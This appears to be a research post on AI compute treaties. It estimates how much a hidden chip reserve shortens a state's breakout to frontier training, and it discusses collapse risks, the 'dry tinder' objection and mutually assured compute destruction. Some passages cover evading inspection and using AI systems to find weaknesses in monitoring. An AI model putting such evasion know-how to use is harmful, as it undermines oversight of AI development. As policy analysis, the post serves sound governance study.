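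Keeping engineers in practice would be harder. MIRI's draft permits monitored training up to 10^24 FLOP, so a state's engineers could legally gain some experience, but a run the size of Grok 4's is 500 times larger than that limit. MIRI also proposes checking the code of any training run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved methods, so rehearsing new techniques on declared chips would be risky. Under Plan A, leading companies would have to publish new algorithms, so engineers could read about them, but they would still need a large cluster to learn how those algorithms behaved at full scale.

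The people who understand frontier training are also few enough to monitor. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to progress. It suggests placing auditors inside organisations that used to do frontier research. A state that planned to use its best engineers when the treaty ended might therefore have to leave them in their ordinary jobs until then, with little chance to practise together.

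Even experienced teams need time to prepare for a much larger training run. According to Berg and Ho, companies first run smaller experiments to see how a model's behaviour changes with size, and "derisking runs" to catch problems before they become expensive. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected. The delays estimated above for the three states of readiness don't include this work. A state could do some of it on a small scale before leaving the treaty, but the largest tests would need the hidden chips.

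## How much time a hidden reserve saves

Once stored chips are running, the training run itself still takes weeks or months. Breakout time is the sum of the two:

breakout time = activation delay + C ÷ (N × s × u)

The activation delay covers everything a state has to do before training starts. C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of one chip and u is the utilisation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists breakout time as an open question. Nobody can yet answer it for a real treaty, so the figures below are calculated from assumed inputs.

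| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Size of the run | 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP |
| Peak speed of one H100e | 989 trillion FLOP per second (about 10^15) |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent |
| Hidden reserve | 500,000 H100e |
| Declared chips | 2 million H100e |
| New chips after a collapse | 50,000 H100e a month |
| Activation delay | None, or 120 days |

At that speed and utilisation, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, so 500,000 chips would finish it in 59 days. The same chips would need 585 days for a run of 10^28 FLOP.

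### How realistic the inputs are

A training run of 10^27 FLOP is about twice the size of Grok 4's and close to outside estimates for the largest runs of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest run will grow by a factor of 4.6 each year, which from Grok 4's level in mid-2025 would give 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027. So 10^27 FLOP is roughly today's frontier, and a treaty signed in a year or two might freeze the frontier at 10^28.

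Real training runs last longer than 59 days but far less than 585. Outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). Berg and Ho assume 100 days, also at 40 per cent utilisation but with 8-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve every training time given here for a fixed number of chips.

The reserve of 500,000 is at the top of the range Aaron Scher guesses for a treaty signed soon, and it matches the covert project in one branch of Plan A. For declared chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's smuggling study suggests that China as a whole had about 2 million.

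The least realistic assumption is 50,000 new chips a month. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs (the AI chips it makes with Google) equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or more than 650,000 a month. The assumption only makes sense for an industry that a war or the treaty has badly damaged, or for a state that can't buy from most of the world's factories.

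### If the declared chips survive

Suppose the treaty collapses and the state takes over the 2 million declared chips on its territory. These chips would finish a run of 10^28 FLOP in 146 days. Adding the 500,000 hidden chips cuts this to 117 days, so the reserve saves 29 days, or a fifth of the time. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, it saves three days out of 15.

Even this saving assumes that the reserve is ready on the first day. If installation takes 120 days, roughly as long as xAI's entire first Colossus project, the declared chips will have completed most of the larger training run before the reserve is ready, and the reserve will shorten that run by only about five days. The smaller run would have finished three months before the reserve was ready.

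The state may not want to use all its declared chips for training, though. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. If the state left half its declared chips serving users, a 10^28 run on the other million would take 293 days, and the reserve would cut that to 195. Hidden chips therefore save more time for a government that is reluctant to switch off AI services its economy depends on.

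Taking chips from companies could still matter much more than hiding them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling America's chips would by itself give a national project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one. The reserve in this example increases the state's existing computing power by only a quarter.

### If the declared chips are gone

If the state has lost its declared chips, it has to wait for new ones. Its number of chips grows every day, so the formula needs a small change:

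chip-days of work = hidden chips × days + ½ × new chips per day × days²

The second term includes a factor of one half because the average new chip has been running for only half the elapsed time. At 50,000 chips a month, or about 1,667 a day, the factories alone would need 187 days to supply the 29 million chip-days for a run of 10^27 operations. With the reserve, the state would finish in 54 days, more than four months sooner.

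An installation delay greatly reduces the time saved here too. If the reserve takes 120 days to set up, the run takes 144 days and the saving falls from 133 days to 43, because chips from the factories have already done about 40 per cent of the work by the time the hidden chips start.

This calculation somewhat understates the time the reserve saves, because it counts every new chip as working from the day it leaves the factory. New chips also need buildings, power and testing. If they also took 120 days to install, both runs would start 120 days later and the reserve would again save 133 days. The time saved depends on how much sooner the hidden chips can start than new ones, and a state that has prepared a site for its reserve could probably use the same site for new chips.

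The assumption about factory output matters more. If a state could get all the TPUs Broadcom ships at its recent rate, it would complete the run in 51 days without a reserve and 34 days with one. Half a million chips would take the damaged industry ten months to make, but only about three weeks at Broadcom's rate.

### If the factories have stopped too

A war over Taiwan, or a treaty that closed the chip factories, could leave everyone without new chips. A state with no reserve would have to wait for production to restart. It would then need another 187 days, at the production rate assumed above, to finish a run of 10^27. If the restart took a year, it would finish after 552 days, compared with 59 days for a state with the reserve.

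The state with the reserve therefore leads by roughly the length of the restart plus four months. Installation time now matters little, because with a 120-day delay that state would still finish about a year earlier.

Even 50,000 hidden chips, a tenth of the assumed number, could complete the run in 585 days. Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more after dismantling, but that assumes nobody has kept any chips back. A fairly small hidden stock could shorten that time considerably, which weakens the argument for dismantling as a way to slow breakout.

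### Why the other chips matter so much

For a fixed number of chips, one formula covers all of this:

time saved = (hidden chips ÷ all chips) × (time without the reserve − the reserve's activation delay)

"All chips" includes the hidden ones. The saving is zero if the delay is longer than the run would have taken anyway. The table applies the formula to a run of 10^28 FLOP with no delay.

| Other chips available | Days without the reserve | Days with 500,000 hidden chips | Time saved |
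|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,926 | 488 | 83% |
| 500,000 | 585 | 293 | 50% |
| 2 million | 146 | 117 | 20% |
| 10 million | 29 | 28 | 5% |

The same half a million chips save more than six years in the top row and about a day and a half in the bottom one. To judge how dangerous a hidden reserve is, analysts therefore need to know both its size and what else the state could use on the day the treaty ends. They would know fairly well what declared chips it could use.

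The formula also means that removing declared chips makes hidden ones more valuable, so a treaty that removes more declared chips depends more on having found the hidden ones. This isn't a decisive argument against removing declared chips, since a state with 2 million of them and no reserve can finish a 10^28 run four times as fast as a state with only 500,000 hidden chips.

### The lead over a rival

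Saving time is only useful to the state if it finishes before its rivals, or at least before they can stop it. A reserve that cuts a run from 146 days to 117 achieves very little if the rival needs only 29. The quantity to calculate is the difference between the two breakout times:

lead = rival's breakout time − state's own breakout time

In the next table, both countries start on the same day with no activation delay. In the first three rows, the state has 2 million declared chips and a hidden reserve of 500,000, and the run is 10^28 FLOP. In the last three, the state has lost its declared chips but still has the reserve and gets 50,000 new chips a month, and the run is 10^27 FLOP.

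| Rival's chips | State finishes (days) | Rival finishes (days) | State's lead (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million declared | 117 | 146 | 29 |
| 2 million declared, 500,000 hidden | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 10 million declared | 117 | 29 | −88 |
| 50,000 new a month | 54 | 187 | 133 |
| 250,000 hidden, 50,000 new a month | 54 | 90 | 36 |
| 500,000 new a month | 54 | 59 | 5 |

The US could plausibly declare ten million chips. The five American developers that Epoch AI tracks were together using about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, and other American companies owned additional chips. If China had hidden half a million chips, it could still be three months behind in an open race, compared with almost four months without the reserve.

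The bottom row should most worry a state planning a breakout. There, a rival with no reserve nearly catches up because its factories produce ten times as much, or half a million a month. That is still less than Broadcom's recent output of TPUs, so a reserve gives a long lead only if something has limited the rival's factories as well as its declared chips.

A state that breaks out also chooses the date. If the rival needs a month to notice and decide what to do, the state's position improves by a month in every row. But surprise also helps a state without a reserve, so only part of that month comes from the hidden chips. A notice period would remove some of the advantage of surprise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that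 long. Rivals could spend those months preparing sites for their own chips.

The two countries may not be equally good at training models either. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If better methods explained the whole seven-month gap, and methods became three times as efficient each year, China would need about 1.9 times as much computation for the same result. With 2 million declared chips on each side, it would need a reserve of about 1.8 million to match the United States. This is an upper limit, since some of the gap comes from having fewer chips, and China might learn the better methods during a long treaty.

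Building a better model often takes new research as well as one large training run, and research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader that has paused. The follower gets 81 per cent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas run out as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would take 4.4 months. The numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

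In Gan's model, a country has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace of research at a given level of capability. Adding 500,000 chips to 2 million would therefore speed up research by about 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single training run. The breakout formula thus overstates the time a reserve saves if the state still has discoveries to make. Gan also finds that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years of a pause in which both countries keep adding declared chips. These additions shorten the time available for a response far more than a modest reserve does in most rows of the table above.

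### Larger and smaller runs

When the declared chips are gone and new ones arrive at 50,000 a month, the reserve provides nearly all the computation for a small run. A large run takes long enough for the supply of new chips to catch up with the reserve.

| Size of the run | Days without the reserve | Days with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 59 | 6 | 90% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 187 | 54 | 71% |
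| 10^28 FLOP | 593 | 364 | 39% |

Measured in days, the reserve saves the most time on the largest run. But few governments would want to wait a year for a model while their rivals were also rearming, so a state might settle for a smaller one, perhaps without losing much. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the figure for Grok 4. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, people who assessed Grok 4 didn't find it markedly better. The reserve alone could repeat a run the size of Claude Opus 4's in nine days.

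Very long runs are also a poor use of chips while methods are improving. A team that starts later can use better methods, so at some point it gains more by waiting than by computing. If efficiency grows by a constant factor each year, the longest run worth starting lasts:

longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor

If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, the longest sensible training run is about 11 months. If they make it six times as efficient, the limit is under seven months. Epoch AI's estimate of this limit also accounts for better hardware and larger budgets, but a state with only the 500,000 hidden chips and no hope of more would gain only from better algorithms. Unless research had stopped, a 585-day run would therefore be a mistake, and the state should wait or train a smaller model.

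### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce C, but estimates of how quickly differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which C falls by a factor of two to six each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, including one, based on 231 language models, that the computation needed for initial training halved every 8.4 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one capability score and estimates how much less computation later models needed to reach the same score.

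The low estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what companies improve. The high estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly later developers reach a level that others have already reached. The table applies their rates to a model that would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, or 585 days on the reserve alone.

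| Estimate | Yearly gain | Training time after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 366 days | 229 days |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7× | 218 days | 81 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 6× | 98 days | 16 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best models | 9× (range 3–40×) | 65 days | 7 days |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 10 days | 4 hours |

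Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold, but it still describes a gain of several times a year as well supported. MIRI's rate applies to a state that wants to copy an existing capability. It is probably much too high for a state trying to get ahead of everyone, because a developer catching up already knows the goal is possible and can often learn from models that have reached it.

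Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after initial training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But loss also falls when a company uses more chips, so this figure doesn't belong in the table. gw explains the faster fall without a permanent change of pace, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its initial training for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once.

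All these rates come from an industry that can run large experiments, which a treaty would restrict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements pay off only at large scale. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might improve efficiency by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods that are valuable in large runs are useless or even harmful in small ones. Researchers limited to 10^24 FLOP by MIRI's draft might therefore miss improvements that would help a run a thousand times larger.

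A state could improve its data more easily. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains come to a little under twofold a year. Collecting and filtering text takes far less hardware than a frontier run. However, their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and they think careful filtering may matter less for large models.

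Better methods help everyone with chips, so they don't necessarily help a state with a reserve to win. Used alongside 2 million declared chips, the reserve saves 29 days on a 10^28 run. If efficiency trebled, it would save about ten days, which is still a fifth of the total. If the declared chips were gone and 50,000 new ones arrived each month, the same efficiency gain would reduce the saving on a 10^27 run from 133 days to 89.

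As training gets faster, the activation delay eventually makes up nearly all of the time a breakout takes. After three years of threefold annual gains, the reserve could train the equivalent of a present-day 10^27 run in about two days, but installing the chips would still take weeks or months, even with a powered building waiting. A state that expected this should hide fewer chips and keep them closer to ready. For the same reason, inspectors should pay more attention to empty data centres as a treaty gets older.

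### Starting from an existing model

A state that breaks out of the treaty doesn't have to train a model from scratch. Companies train a leading model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the later stage, which is largely reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage.

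The second stage of training can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, apparently on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the best model in September 2026 scored 166. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to the second stage, apart from one larger model.

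A state that kept a copy of a strong pre-treaty model could therefore skip pretraining and use its reserve for the second stage. The amount of computation needed for that stage isn't public. If it took 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the smaller run assumed above, the reserve and the new chips would finish in six days.

Starting from an existing model makes breakout much faster, but a rival with an equally good model could do the same. With only 50,000 new chips a month, the rival would finish in 59 days instead of 187, and the state's lead would fall from 133 days to 53. The lead would grow only if the state's starting model were better than the rival's, and at present the best models are American.

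There may also be a limit to how much an old model can improve without new pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3 and had made a huge leap by GPT-6.2, so the company evidently still finds pretraining worth paying for. A state with a model several years old might improve it quickly with the second stage of training and then need a full new run anyway.

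### Experiments, failures and running the model

The formula counts only one successful run. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other companies. Transformer reports that some people suspect Grok 4 was disappointing for its size because xAI hadn't made the algorithmic improvements its competitors had.

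If a state needed as much computation for experiments as for the final run, the reserve alone would take 117 days for a 10^27 model instead of 59. The reserve would also save more time compared with relying on new chips, about 165 days instead of 133.

Failed runs have a similar effect. If one attempt in three failed and the team noticed only at the end, the average time on the reserve would rise from 59 to 88 days. This estimate is pessimistic, because competent teams notice most problems much earlier. But a rushed team using old chips and untested software would probably do worse than a company does now, and a state planning a breakout can't count on finishing in the average time.

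A hidden reserve also helps after training, when the state needs chips to run the model. The state might want thousands or millions of copies working on weapons, cyberattacks or further AI research, and it can use the hidden chips to run them as soon as training ends. In the example with 50,000 new chips a month, the state finishes its 10^27 run on day 54 with about 590,000 chips. A rival with the same factory output but no reserve finishes on day 187, when the state has about 812,000 chips to run its model and the rival has 312,000.

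## What scenario studies say happens when a deal breaks down

The value of a hidden chip reserve depends largely on how many other chips its owner has left when the treaty ends. No compute treaty has ever ended, so the best guide is a handful of scenario studies in which forecasters imagine a deal in detail and ask how it might fail. Their numbers are expert judgements, though some are supported by a model.

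Plan A is the most detailed of these studies. AI Futures Project drew on tabletop exercises and conversations with AI developers and security experts. It recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what would happen afterwards, so its estimates of collapse assume that the US and China have signed. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This objection casts more doubt on whether there will be a deal than on the forecasts of how it would fail.

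There is little to check those forecasts against. The day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) published *Plan A*, a list of research topics. It says that the team is still very uncertain about the best strategy, and that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth.

### How likely a deal is to fail

One of Plan A's authors estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. The figure comes from a colleague's supplement on how deals decline, and Friedman gives it as roughly 48 per cent. The team has also estimated a 35 to 40 per cent risk over the first five years, with wide error bars. About half of that is the risk that the deal dissolves, and the other half is the risk that it survives on paper but stops working properly. If the same split held over ten years, the chance of outright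 collapse would be about a quarter.

If the yearly risk were constant, a 35 to 40 per cent chance of collapse within five years would imply about 58 to 64 per cent within ten. The forecasters' ten-year estimate is lower, so they seem to expect the deal to be most fragile in its early years. One of them suggests that better AI would help the parties develop technology to stabilise the deal, but isn't confident, because AI progress could also destabilise it. An early collapse would suit the owner of a hidden reserve, because its chips would have had less time to become outdated.

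The author who gives the 50 per cent figure estimates about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to do so and forces the parties to act. This overall judgement draws on the model-based estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert around 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and allows for the possibility that neither country tries. The team assumes that an American project could divert a similar amount but has studied that case less closely.

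Breakdown therefore looks two and a half times as likely as a successful covert project. The author thinks its consequences would be about 1.3 times as good, which isn't enough to change which risk is greater. If a successful covert project left a 20 per cent chance of a good future, a breakdown would leave 26 per cent. Multiplying each shortfall from 100 per cent by the probability of that outcome gives an expected loss of 37 percentage points from breakdown and 16 from covert projects. The 20 per cent figure is illustrative, though it matches the author's estimate for a world with no slowdown.

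Astral Codex Ten also ranks the collapse of the deal first and hidden chips second, but Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario, so this isn't independent support. The post's reason is that a deal can collapse at any time, whereas a project running on hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, by AI Futures Project's calculation. The post describes a project with 1.5 per cent of China's chips. If China started with 8 per cent of the world's stock, this would be 0.12 per cent of the total, near the bottom of the forecasters' range for what China could divert. A larger project might need less time.

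A hidden reserve doesn't fit neatly into either category. If its owner keeps it switched off until the deal fails, the chips could make the breakdown more dangerous without having been part of a covert project that overtook the deal. If inspectors find the chips first, the discovery could cause the breakdown. The two percentages overlap, so they can't simply be added.

### The dry tinder objection

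Plan A is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. Under the plan, the US and China hold back new algorithms from about 2030 but keep building data centres. In July 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Davidson argues that building data centres while holding back algorithms could make the eventual danger much worse. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piled up in a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

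The calculation starts from AI Futures Project's own forecasts. Computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson rounds this to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so:

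speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

| Collapse in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100× (two tenfold increases) | 25× | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× (four tenfold increases) | About 600× | Less than a day |

The 2040 speed-up ranges from about 240-fold to 1,600-fold across the forecast range for growth after 2033. The result depends even more on the fivefold rule. In Gan's model of research, a country has to quadruple its computing power to double its pace, which would reduce the speed-ups to 10-fold in 2033 and 100-fold in 2040. A year-long explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040. Both rules are large extrapolations, because nobody has seen research done with 10,000 times more computing power, but governments would have very little time to respond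 even under the slower one.

Unused algorithms would also accumulate under Plan A. Companies can research new methods but must publish them, and the Consortium (the group of countries that runs the deal) decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear and a stronger reason to move first.

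How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little to the danger. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the build-up could create a new danger.

Speed may also matter less than what people have learned by the time an explosion starts. Plan A argues that if the deal failed after three years, the world would already have used improved AI systems for a great deal of safety research, whereas a complete halt of the same length would have produced much less useful work. This argument is reasonable for a collapse in 2033, but it is harder to apply to an explosion that finishes within a day, because people could use only the lessons they had already built into their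 AI systems.

The forecasters accept much of the objection. One of them writes that the extra chips could easily make a failed deal more dangerous than no slowdown. They still want to build the chips because guards and inspectors can watch them, while algorithms leak. One author roughly estimates that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of capability progress if companies published all their research. The share would be 24 per cent if selected auditors and researchers worked in isolation and released only redacted reports, and 7 per cent under very strict secrecy. More computing power also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in readable text.

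A hidden reserve is tiny beside Plan A's declared stock. Suppose China hides one million H100e when the world has 200 million, roughly the forecasters' median. After 10,000-fold growth, the world would have 2 trillion, and China's share in the scenario is 20 per cent, or 400 billion. If those chips survived the deal, adding the hidden million would shorten a 100-day training run by about 22 seconds. The reserve would matter only if something removed nearly all the declared chips, which Plan A calls for if the deal fails.

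### Mutually assured compute destruction

The proposal is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Once the deal was in force, the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the US. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, but each could destroy its own equipment before the other captured it. In Davidson's account, each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

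The forecasters chose these places so that the data centres would be easy to destroy, if possible without bloodshed. They think that if the data centres were far from the rival, the two countries would be more likely to fight over them, one country might seize and hold them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. The plan also puts chip factories and robots in exposed zones, since a country that kept them could soon rebuild what it had lost.

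The two countries would each keep an openly agreed reserve, which the forecasters call cold storage, rather than destroy everything, and would fall back on it if the deal failed. The forecasters want these reserves to be smaller and less dangerous than the full stock, and each country's share to reflect the balance of power before the deal. Over time the countries could add to the reserves AI models with strong safety features, or special chips that can run only those models.

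Davidson gives the shares of the world's computing power that each side would have in 2040.

| | US | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before destruction | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After destruction, from cold storage alone | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The US has less than twice as much computing power as China before the destruction and ten times as much afterwards, because the reserves restore the old balance. Unlike with a hidden reserve, both sides know the size of an agreed one and can plan around it.

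### How agreed reserves change the value of hidden ones

If cold storage held every chip that existed before the deal, China would be left with 16 million H100e out of 200 million. A hidden million would then add about 6 per cent to China's computing power, up from 0.00025 per cent before its declared chips were destroyed. The same million would add 0.6 per cent to the American reserve of 160 million. Hidden chips therefore matter far more after declared chips are destroyed, and the same number would give China a percentage increase ten times larger than it would give the US.

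The size of the agreed reserves matters just as much. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which China has one million hidden H100e, the US has none, and both countries start a run of 10^28 FLOP on the same day at 40 per cent utilisation. It leaves out the time needed to install the chips.

| Cold storage, as a share of all chips before the deal | US finishes | China finishes without hidden chips | China finishes with hidden chips |
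|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 days | 18 days | 17 days |
| 10% | 18 days | 183 days | 113 days |
| 1% | 183 days | 1,829 days | 252 days |
| None | Must wait for new chips | Must wait for new chips | 293 days |

Large agreed reserves make the hidden chips almost irrelevant, but they also let everyone return to frontier training within days or weeks. Small reserves slow everyone down, but the result depends much more on who has hidden chips. With no agreed reserves, China would be the only country able to start training. The forecasters understandably want a smaller, less frightening reserve, but negotiators would have to keep it well above the largest stock that either side might plausibly have hidden.

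Ruling out a hidden stock would get harder as the world built more chips. To rule out one of one million H100e when the world total is 200 million, inspectors would have to account for 99.5 per cent of the total. With 20 billion, as in 2033 on the assumptions above, they would have to account for 99.995 per cent. By 2040 an error of one part in 100,000 would leave 20 million H100e unaccounted for, more than China's whole agreed reserve. New chips diverted during the deal could therefore matter more than any that a state hid before it, even though they would be a tiny number compared with the declared stock. One of the forecasters acknowledges that verification gets harder in this way.

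### Would anyone carry out the destruction?

Davidson doubts that the parties could detect a violation fast enough. If an intelligence explosion took only days, it could be over before anyone confirmed the violation. Even if the other side caught it halfway, the violator might already have copied its new models and algorithms to a safe place, which would give it a head start in the next race. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need to study the same weaknesses.

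Destroying the data centres might also take too long. A violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson proposes keeping each country's military away from its own data centres and from the countries surrounding those centres. This would be harder to arrange once a third power catches up. If some European data centres were within China's reach, the US would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe might cheat together.

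He worries most about whether a government would give the order to destroy the other country's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here, the fear of retaliation would discourage the punishment meant to enforce the deal. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Destruction would also cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, while the US might keep whatever it had learned by cheating.

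Destroying the machines, as the government had promised, would have an enormous economic cost. In Plan A, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. Most of the economy would depend on those machines. Davidson sees a small early example of such economic pressure in Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips.

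A hidden reserve would weaken this kind of deterrence further, because its owner would have less to lose from destruction. The difference would be slight with full cold storage. But if China's agreed reserve were only 160,000 H100e, a hidden reserve of one million H100e would leave it with more than seven times as much computing power as its rival expected. A government with that advantage might try to provoke the destruction.

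Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing of data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy before anyone had time to check it. Friedman considers false alarms a danger even when people make the decision. He also points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, while these data centres would be valuable and exposed. A country that expected to lose its data centres might rush to use them first. The temptation would be stronger in 2040 than in 2033, because an intelligence explosion that took only hours could finish before the other side acted.

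Plan A's forecasters argue that neither country would gain by trying to seize a site as long as the destruction mechanisms are robust, because the attempt would destroy the chips and leave both with their agreed reserves. This doesn't resolve the doubt about political will, which may partly explain the forecasters' high estimate for breakdown.

### Disputes that could end the deal

A deal could also fail without anyone secretly breaking it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that Plan A gives countries detailed ways to watch and destroy each other's chips but hardly any rules for settling disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want it banned. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each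 other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

The critic asks whether governments would sign a deal in which an argument like that might ruin both economies. Nuclear powers can detect a missile launch by radar, but evidence of a dangerous AI project would be less clear, and might be no more than the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts. A government could also use the threat of destruction for other purposes. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, for example, Chinese leaders might see an advantage in destroying both sides' data centres.

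That last example looks less serious once the agreed reserves are included, since the US would still have ten times as many chips as China. It would be more serious if the reserves were small or China had hidden a lot of chips.

AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen correctly. It would welcome a better system of governance, but thinks research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if countries had to handle each dispute as it arose. This is a fair argument that the plan is better than no deal. But governments deciding whether to stay in the deal would make a narrower comparison between the next concession and the consequences of leaving.

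The balance of power would also keep changing. Friedman argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions the United States would find hardest to accept. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. The critic on LessWrong puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that China would accept such an intrusive deal to avoid falling behind. Kokotajlo's team replied that whichever country was behind would have more reason to want a deal. If so, either country's support for the deal could weaken as its position improved.

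Davidson also worries that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would enter the race nearly level with the US. If both sides did destroy them, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips but would still have the world's best published algorithms and probably much better chip technology than before. Those algorithms would also make old hidden chips more useful.

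### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through software. If the deal collapsed, countries would then have roughly the old stock of chips instead of one 100 or 10,000 times larger. He also thinks it would be easier to change course. If software progress proved too dangerous, countries could build more chips, although that would take time. If countries under Plan A found they couldn't reliably destroy data centres, they would have to persuade each other to give up equipment their economies already depended on.

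Davidson isn't sure that his version is safer. The most efficient software may use internal representations that people can't follow, whereas models with more computing power can reason in readable text. Better algorithms would also leak to covert projects. He suggests tighter security, algorithms that work well only at very large scale, and software that runs badly on anything but the chips at approved sites.

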